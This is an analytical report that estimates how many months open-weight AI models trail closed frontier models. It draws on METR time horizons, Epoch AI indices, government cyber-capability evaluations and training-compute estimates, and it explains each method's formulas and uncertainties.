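*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

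Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of how long their successful attempts took, so if one person succeeds in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. The researchers fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its successes and failures:

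chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles item response theory, except that a task's difficulty comes from human working time instead of from the models' results. For an invented model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, it gives:

| Task length | Chance of success |
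| --- | --- |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

A model's 50% chance of success at a given task length mostly comes from differences between tasks, not from luck on each attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

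### Two ways to turn horizons into months

One way to measure the lag is to count back from an open-weight model's release to the release of the first closed model with a time horizon at least as long. Raschka matches models this way using index scores.

The other is to count doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier's horizon grew exponentially, doubling every 207 days. If D is the doubling time, then:

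L = D × log₂(closed horizon / open horizon)

Suppose the best closed model has a horizon of four hours and the best open-weight model has a horizon of one hour. A fourfold difference is two doublings, so the open-weight model lags by eight months if the horizon doubles every four months, or by 14 months if it doubles every seven.

METR's own figures could produce that much disagreement. After enlarging the suite to 228 tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. As with the ECI, the rate should come from the period in which closed models advanced from the open-weight model's level to their present one.

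Matching doesn't need a doubling time, but it does need older closed models with results on the same tasks.

### METR's results for open-weight models

METR's results for open-weight models come from Time Horizon 1.0, the first version of its suite. The table matches each open-weight model with closed models by comparing their horizons from that version. The last column repeats the matching with 80% horizons, which can lead to a different closed model.

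| Open-weight model | 50% horizon | First closed model at that level | Lag at 50% | Lag at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-72B, June 2024 | 2 minutes | GPT-4, 5 minutes | 15 months | 15 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 5 minutes | GPT-4, 5 minutes | 18 months | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 18 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19 minutes | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 32 minutes | o1, 41 minutes | 5 months | 8 months |
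| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 45 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 minutes | 5 months | 5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 58 minutes | o4-mini, 79 minutes, and o3, 94 minutes | 7 months | 8 months |

The original DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025 isn't in the table. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes it as slightly better than o1-preview and roughly level with the frontier of September 2024, which makes it about four months behind.

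The two Qwen models make the early lag look longer than it probably was. METR didn't publish a horizon for Llama 3.1 405B, which was close to the best closed models on the ECI in the summer of 2024. From DeepSeek-V3 onwards, the lag at 50% stays between four and seven months.

These lags are measured on release day, so the average lag over time would be longer. METR ran the models on other companies' servers (Novita AI's for Kimi K2 Thinking), which could have lowered their scores, as it could have on other private tests.

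### Is Kimi K2 Thinking seven or eight months behind?

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025 (Willison, 2025). Its time horizon is 58 minutes, two minutes longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Under the strict matching rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't count as having reached Kimi's level, so the lag is just under seven months, counted from the release of o3 and o4-mini in April 2025.

Eight months is the better estimate of the lag. The two-minute difference between Kimi and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far too small to take seriously, since METR's 95% interval for Claude runs from 28 to 94 minutes. Treating the two models as equal gives a lag of 8.4 months, and interpolating between Claude and o3, as scaling01 does for index scores, gives 8.3 months. At 80% reliability, Claude is slightly ahead of Kimi, with a horizon of 15 minutes against 12.

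Counting doublings carefully gives a similar answer. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, the longest time horizon of any closed model was GPT-5's 138 minutes, which is 1.25 doublings above Kimi's 58 minutes. The next table converts that gap to months using the three doubling times that METR calculated from version 1.0 of its task suite.

| Period used for the doubling time | Doubling time | Time from Kimi's level to GPT-5's | With GPT-5's age added |
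| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 6.8 months | 9.8 months |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 8.0 months | 11.0 months |

The last column is comparable with the matching method's results. Multiplying doublings by a doubling time covers only the period up to GPT-5's release, three months before Kimi K2 Thinking came out. The first row uses the most suitable doubling time, because closed models passed Kimi's level in 2025. It gives a lag of 7.5 months, in the middle of the range from the matching method.

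### Mixing versions of the suite

The January 2026 update changed the measured horizons of many existing models. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. Comparing Kimi's old figure with GPT-5's new one would widen the gap from 1.25 doublings to 1.9, adding more than two months to the lag at 109 days per doubling.

METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 earlier models, and none of the open-weight models in the table above has a published horizon on the new version. METR gives several reasons for leaving models out, including that some were far from the frontier when they were released. This makes sense for tracking the frontier, but it excludes the models needed to measure a lag.

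### How much do the errors matter?

METR's horizons are more useful for measuring a lag than their wide intervals suggest. Kwa and colleagues explain that the errors are highly correlated between models. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, and much of the error will cancel out in a comparison of two models. It wouldn't cancel out fully if open-weight models were good at different tasks from closed ones.

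If the remaining error on Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon is a third in either direction, the horizon could be anywhere from 39 to 77 minutes. At 39 minutes, the earliest closed model to match it would be o1, from December 2024, and the lag would be 11 months. At 77 minutes, the earliest match would still be o4-mini, and the lag would stay at just under seven months.

Errors in the human times matter less. On a set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the length of a task depends heavily on who does it. But if every task in the suite took people twice as long, every horizon would double and the lag would stay the same. The errors distort the lag only if they differ between short and long tasks. That is a real concern in the newer suite, where METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and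 used estimates for the rest.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results on the 228 tasks to test whether tasks get steadily harder for models as the time they take humans increases. Their analysis allowed difficulty to rise faster at some task lengths than at others. They found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

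METR's horizons still seem to work well as an ability scale, on which each doubling is a similar step, even where the minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, their scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. Counting doublings therefore still seems a reasonable way to measure the lag. DeepSeek-V3's 18 minutes is a doubtful description of the tasks it could do, but its position relative to closed models is more reliable. The problem doesn't affect Kimi K2 Thinking, which is above the flat region.

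### The ceiling and the missing models

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a 50% horizon of "likely at least 16 hours". METR warned that its task suite couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

A ceiling like this limits estimates based on doubling time sooner than it limits matching. Suppose an open-weight model had reached four hours on the same version of the suite. At 89 days per doubling, it would have been at least two doublings, or six months, behind Mythos Preview, with no upper limit on the estimate. Matching would still have given a definite answer, because Claude Opus 4.5 had passed four hours in November 2025. Matching fails only when open-weight models get close to the ceiling.

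The bigger problem is that METR's tracker had no such open-weight model. Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025, was still the newest open-weight model there in August 2026, although METR had since added several closed models. METR says it lacks the capacity to cover every notable release. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3 December 2026 would give a lag of 21 months, but most of that would reflect METR's choice of models to test. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out after Kimi K2 Thinking.

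METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer tasks, so it can measure the best closed models again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Measuring the current lag also requires an open-weight model's result on the same tasks.

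### Lyptus Research's horizons for hacking tasks

Lyptus Research has measured a newer open-weight model's time horizon on offensive cybersecurity, which involves finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The study used METR's method with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus is an Australian non-profit that grew out of work by Sean Peters, as he explains in a comment on his grant page, *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*.

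*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. The frontier's horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. According to a summary of the study, the open-weight model was GLM-5, which came out in February 2026.

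The lag happens to equal the recent doubling time, so if Lyptus measured it along its trend line, GLM-5 was one doubling behind, with a horizon of about an hour and a half. At the slower doubling time, one doubling would be a lag of 9.8 months. The estimate also depends on a single open-weight model.

The token budget affected the measured horizon more than the gap between open-weight and closed models did. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate. Comparing GLM-5 at two million tokens with GPT-5.3 Codex at ten million would raise the estimated lag from about six months to about 16.

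Some of that rise may come from the second chance rather than the extra tokens. According to the summary, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. A retry after a failure would raise a model's chance of finishing a task from 50% to 75% with the same budget, if the two attempts were independent. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time.

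Lyptus's horizons also can't be combined with Peters's earlier ones. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study that used five benchmarks and found a horizon of six minutes for the best models. Reaching three hours by February 2026 would take about five doublings in eight months, or one every seven weeks. Neither study found growth nearly that fast, so most of the increase probably comes from changes in the tasks, the human times and the set-up. An open-weight model tested only in the later study could look far ahead of closed models tested only in the earlier one.

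## Do separate measurements of cyber skill agree?

Lyptus Research estimates that open-weight models lag the closed frontier by 5.7 months in cyber skill. Two government institutes, one British and one American, also published comparisons in 2026, as did Epoch AI and Anthropic. The estimated lags range from about four to seven months, but the comparisons cover different models, tasks and dates.

### Short tasks and long simulated attacks

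The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It uses 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, and several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. Models got five attempts at each narrow task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The main range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model on it ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps completed.

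| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | Cyber ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |

AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on the ranges. Its lag there was roughly seven months at minimum, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't at the closed cyber frontier even when it was new, and other closed models may have reached V4 Pro's level before Sonnet 4.5 did.

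AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence, partly because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalls on a range because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stopped, so one difficult step could account for much of the difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month one.

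The narrow tasks have weaknesses too. GLM-5.2's parity with Opus 4.6 on the hardest work is based on only eight expert-level tasks out of 70. The suite is also nearly saturated. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks. An open-weight model that did the same would look level with them, even if it was much worse at sustained attacks. The noisier seven-month figure is arguably more relevant for judging what a model can do without human help.

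In 2025, AISI's internal tests found a lag of 6 to 10 months. Whether open-weight models have since narrowed the gap in ability depends on how fast closed frontier models were improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months.

| Assumption about the closed frontier | Gap in 2025 (8 months, mid-range) | Gap in 2026 (5.5 months, mid-range) |
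| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 | 1.0 doublings | 1.2 doublings |
| Doubling time was 4.7 months throughout | 1.7 doublings | 1.2 doublings |

The February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, which supports the second row. Open-weight models therefore probably gained some ground. If the frontier was also speeding up, they gained less than the shorter lag in months suggests.

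### The American institute's estimate for the same model

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 at about the same time, applying its usual statistical model to cyber benchmarks alone. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which is also a lag of about four months. The match is approximate, since GLM-5.2 scored 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond and Opus 4.6 had scored 46% in CAISI's spring evaluation. Still, two institutes using different tasks matched GLM-5.2 with the same closed model, which is better evidence than either result alone.

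CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by six months overall, compared with four months in cyber. Its overall rating was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI instead found a longer lag in cyber, with headline figures of four months on the general index and six to seven months on the cyber index.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) introduced the Cyber ECI in June. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks using a modified version of the method behind Epoch AI's other single-field indices. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw. Epoch AI took the scores from public leaderboards, papers and developers' own reports, and read some off published charts.

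Some tests needed adjusting because a perfect score was impossible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow the full attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum. A model that succeeds on 292 flaws therefore gets 50% instead of 33%. Without this correction, the best models would seem to level off well below 100%, and the index would understate their lead.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared open-weight and closed models on the index. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Its score matched that of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier.

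Epoch AI's estimate isn't fully independent of the others. When Epoch AI introduced the index, its sources included AISI's narrow tasks and ranges, two of the tests that Lyptus had run, and ExploitBench, which CAISI also uses. An error in AISI's tests could therefore affect both AISI's estimate and Epoch AI's.

### A gap of 44 points on ExploitBench

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights, and updated their results in August. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome, and gives partial credit for how far an attack gets. The table combines the assessment's results with more exact scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier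 US models by a wide margin*.

| | ExploitBench score | Tasks on which it reached the top level | Average steps on the 32-step range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading closed models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 |

The institutes don't convert Kimi K3's 44-point deficit into months. As with ECI points, that would require knowing how fast closed models' scores rose from Kimi's level.

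A steady rate would be a poor guide on ExploitBench anyway, because its scoring allows sudden jumps. A model that reaches the top level on a task gets all 16 of the available credits, including any for levels it skipped. Suppose a model with Kimi's score learned to reach the top level on 20 of the 41 tasks and improved on nothing else. If it had done equally well on both groups of tasks before, its new score would be:

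(20 × 100% + 21 × 32.2%) / 41 = 65.3%

One new ability would then account for 33 of the 44 points. A developer might need a year or a single training run to produce that ability.

Measuring the lag requires scores from older closed models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the oldest of the three, to selected partners on 7 April, 100 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Kimi was therefore at least three months behind on this test, and more if an earlier closed model had also passed 32%. Scores from the two reports aren't exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21% in one and 24% in the other.

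Kimi K3 also completed the whole range once in ten runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better basis for comparison.

For these tests, the institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which block many requests for help with attacks. The scores therefore measure what the models can do without those safeguards. The lag would probably be shorter if it were measured against the safeguarded versions that ordinary customers can use.

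### How much of the disagreement comes from dates?

GLM-5.3, the newest open-weight model in these comparisons, has the widest spread of estimates. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI's parent agency put the model about four months behind the leading US systems. The table compares that figure with the others.

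| Measured by | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber ranges | About 7 months or more |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber rating | 4 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment | About 4 months |
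| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6–7 months |

For GLM-5.2, the measured lag depends more on the kind of test than on who ran it. AISI's two results differ by almost three months, but its narrow-task result agrees with CAISI's.

The two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag could differ because the organisations counted back from different dates. CAISI's four months, counted from the model's August release, lead back to April. Epoch AI's six to seven months lead back to mid-March to mid-April if counted from 16 October, when it published its finding. In that case, both organisations matched GLM-5.3 with closed models of about the same age. If both counted from August, they disagree, because Epoch AI's figure would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of January or February. That disagreement would be important because closed models made an unusually large advance in April.

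### The jump of April 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber skill (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Only partners selected by Anthropic could use Mythos Preview, so the size of the jump in frontier cyber skill depends on whether the frontier includes restricted models.

Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range in three of ten attempts, while the version that partners received completed it in six, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Epoch AI found that the early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some people saw no large difference between the two models.

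AISI's lag of four to seven months contains almost no information about this jump. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November and February, so its lag would have been the same whatever closed developers released in April. In an invented example, open-weight models gain 5 points every two months, and the closed frontier takes either a small or a large step in April.

| | Small step | Large step |
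| --- | --- | --- |
| Best closed score, February 2026 | 60 | 60 |
| Best closed score, April 2026 | 65 | 90 |
| Best open-weight score, June 2026 | 60 | 60 |
| Score gap in June | 5 points | 30 points |
| Time lag in June | 4 months | 4 months |
| Open-weight models reach the April score | August 2026 | June 2027 |
| Time taken to catch the April model | 4 months | 14 months |

The lag can look short even after open-weight models pass the February level. In August, the best open-weight model scores 65. Because closed models improved in a large step, the oldest closed model scoring at least 65 is the April one. The lag is therefore still four months, although the open-weight model is 25 points below the April model. The lag then grows with time, reaching the full 14 months only when an open-weight model scores 90. Kimi K3 may be a real example, since its minimum lag of three months on ExploitBench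 comes from matching its 32% with Mythos Preview's 57%.

### Has an open-weight model caught up with the jump?

On one measure, GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level in August 2026. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have reached it between about March and June 2027. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be chance.

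Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that open-weight models with strong exploit-building abilities now exist. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and uses the result to argue that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards are dangerous, so independent replication would be valuable.

Results on longer tasks are less favourable to GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular tested it on CyScenarioBench, which requires models to complete attacks with many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. If Irregular ran every scenario equally often, the model succeeded in at most 23% of its runs. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of its runs, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. The scenarios may have changed between the two tests, but these results suggest that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat behind April's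 Mythos Preview on long attacks.

Irregular also found signs that memorisation inflates some cyber scores. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source software, code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs researchers examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. ExploitBench also uses publicly known flaws, so memorised material could have helped both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview there.

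GLM-5.3 therefore probably matched much of the April jump in exploit-building within five months, but not all of it on longer attacks. Closed models had also improved further by then. In tests that weren't identical to GLM-5.3's, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten Irregular scenarios.

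## How large is the gap in training compute?

All the lags so far, including the cyber lags, depend on how well models perform. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, allows a comparison that contamination and benchmark-targeting can't distort. However, closed developers rarely publish it, and two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in ability.

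### How researchers estimate it

For an open-weight model, the usual estimate is:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and training requires about four more to calculate how the parameter should change.

The formula counts only active parameters because most leading open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the model 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. So:

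6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all the parameters would make the answer 31 times too high.

The next version, Kimi K2.5, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to AgentWiki. If Moonshot added these to K2's 15.5 trillion, the formula gives 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 5.8 × 10²⁴.

Closed developers usually publish neither number. If the hardware is known, researchers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the training time. Suppose a closed developer trained a model for 100 days on chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it used between 10,000 and 20,000 chips, running at 30% to 50% of top speed, the total could be anywhere from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a more than threefold range.

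Researchers sometimes have to guess a model's training compute from that of a related model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts OpenAI's o1 at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the figure for DeepSeek-R1, and calls this a "speculative guesstimate". It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training, which taught the model to reason, added relatively little compute.

Epoch AI grades the entries in its model data as Confident, Likely, Speculative, Unverified or Unknown. The grade seems to apply to the whole entry and not just the compute figure, since Kimi K2.6 is graded Confident but has no compute figure.

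### Less compute than GPT-4

The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates and grades, with each model's ECI from the May 2026 data.

| Model | Weights | Release | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Grade | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 142.2 |
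| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148.2 |

All four open-weight models used less training compute than GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 used just over a quarter as much, although it came out almost three years later and scores 22 points higher on ECI. If lag is the time since a closed model first matched or exceeded it, Kimi K2.5 was at least 34 months behind in training compute at its release, but less than six months behind in ECI, where GPT-5 was the first closed model to score at least as high.

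Some open-weight models have used more compute. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so it would have passed GPT-4's total training compute after 8.6 trillion tokens, just over half as many as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. The leading open-weight models of 2025 were much better than Llama 3.1 405B but probably used less compute.

The raw gap also depends heavily on which closed model is used as the frontier. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 about 86 times as much. But Grok 4 scores lower than GPT-5, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size, so the larger ratio is weak evidence of who was ahead. The smaller ratio is also uncertain, because if the estimate for GPT-5 is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the true ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 34.

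Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 make a cleaner comparison because their ECI scores are almost identical and neither compute figure is graded Speculative. DeepSeek-R1 came out three months later and used about an eighth of the compute.

In Interconnects, Lambert also sees a steady gap of about six months, although many people expected the top three American labs to extend their lead because they have vastly more resources for training and research.

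### How much compute did Kimi K3 use?

Epoch AI's May data has no compute figures for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6, and it predates Kimi K3. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters for K3, of which 104 billion are active. Training K3 therefore takes 3.25 times as much compute per token as training K2, but total training compute also depends on the number of tokens.

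| Training tokens | Kimi K3's compute |
| --- | --- |
| 15.5 trillion, as for K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 30.5 trillion, as estimated for K2.5 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 34 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, level with GPT-4 |
| 106 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, level with GPT-5 |

In July 2026, K3's training compute was close to GPT-4's or below it, unless Moonshot used far more data than before. scaling01 calls K3 the first open-weight model larger than GPT-4, which supposedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. That comparison uses total parameters, so it doesn't show that K3 took more compute to train.

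### Epoch AI's study of November 2024

Researchers have often used compute as a proxy for ability. In a study published in November 2024, Epoch AI compared the benchmark results and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Ben Cottier, the lead researcher, told TIME that the best open models lagged closed ones by about a year. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the lag varied from 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

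The study found that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. On the separate WeirdML test, described in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Llama also took more than a year.

The 16 months run from GPT-4's release to Llama's. Llama's lag of about a month on the ECI is counted from the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two figures don't conflict.

*Beyond the Binary* reports that Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly. TIME suggested that an open Llama 4 could shrink it further, but Llama 4 was a disappointment. Most of the catching up came with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, two months after the study, using perhaps a tenth of o1's compute. The study had noted that open models can sometimes match closed ones with less compute because algorithms have improved, but the size of the difference made raw compute a much weaker guide to the lag.

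### Converting months into compute

Better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of compute. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

If training methods become three times as efficient every year, they improve about 23-fold in the 34 months between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5. Kimi's 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then be worth about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with GPT-4's methods, or more than six times GPT-4's total. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead, Kimi's compute would be worth about 47 times GPT-4's total. So a newer model can be better despite using less raw compute.

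The compute-equivalent gap is the factor by which the weaker model's training compute would have to grow, with its methods unchanged, to match the stronger model. It follows from the time lag in three steps:

1. L years ago, the closed frontier had the same ability as today's best open-weight model. Assume that equal ability means equal effective compute, and call that amount E.
2. Each year since then, closed developers' physical compute has grown by a factor p and the efficiency of their methods by a factor a. The frontier's effective compute is now E × (p × a)^L.
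3. Dividing by E leaves the compute-equivalent gap, (p × a)^L.

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Four months is a third of a year, so an open-weight developer that lags by four months would need about 2.5 times its present compute (the cube root of 15) to reach the frontier.

The result depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers dispute. Estimates of annual progress include 3x, 6x, and 16x to 60x. The table keeps physical compute growth at fivefold.

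| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Gap for a 4-month lag | Gap for a 6-month lag | Gap for an 8-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 15× | 2.5× | 3.9× | 6.1× |
| 6× | 30× | 3.1× | 5.5× | 9.7× |
| 16× | 80× | 4.3× | 8.9× | 19× |
| 60× | 300× | 6.7× | 17× | 45× |

If effective training compute grows 15 to 30 times a year, a four-month lag is a gap of about 3 times and an eight-month lag is a gap of 6 to 10 times. Across all the estimates of algorithmic progress, the gap for an eight-month lag could be 6 to 45 times.

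The growth rate of physical compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply that it grew only 1.6 times a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but 3.9 times a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, those rates would reduce the gap for a four-month lag to a factor of between 1.7 and 2.3.

### Which rate of algorithmic progress fits?

The formula requires the rate at which closed developers improved their own methods during the lag. An estimate based on how quickly later models match old results with less compute would be too high, because the developers of later models already know which approach works and can train on the leader's outputs.

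DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how large that error could be. If the eightfold reduction in compute over three months came entirely from general algorithmic progress, that progress would be reducing compute requirements about 4,000-fold a year. Most of the reduction must have another explanation, such as differences between the two companies' methods, training on a stronger model's outputs or errors in the compute estimates.

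A comparison of Moonshot's own models gives a smaller figure. Moonshot says that a new architecture and better training and data recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, which came out a year earlier. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, it used 3.25 times as much physical compute and about eight times as much effective compute. If it trained on 30.5 trillion tokens, it used 16 times as much effective compute. Both estimates depend on Moonshot's claim about its own work, and they describe an open-weight developer, not the closed frontier. They still make the lower rows of the table look less likely than the upper ones.

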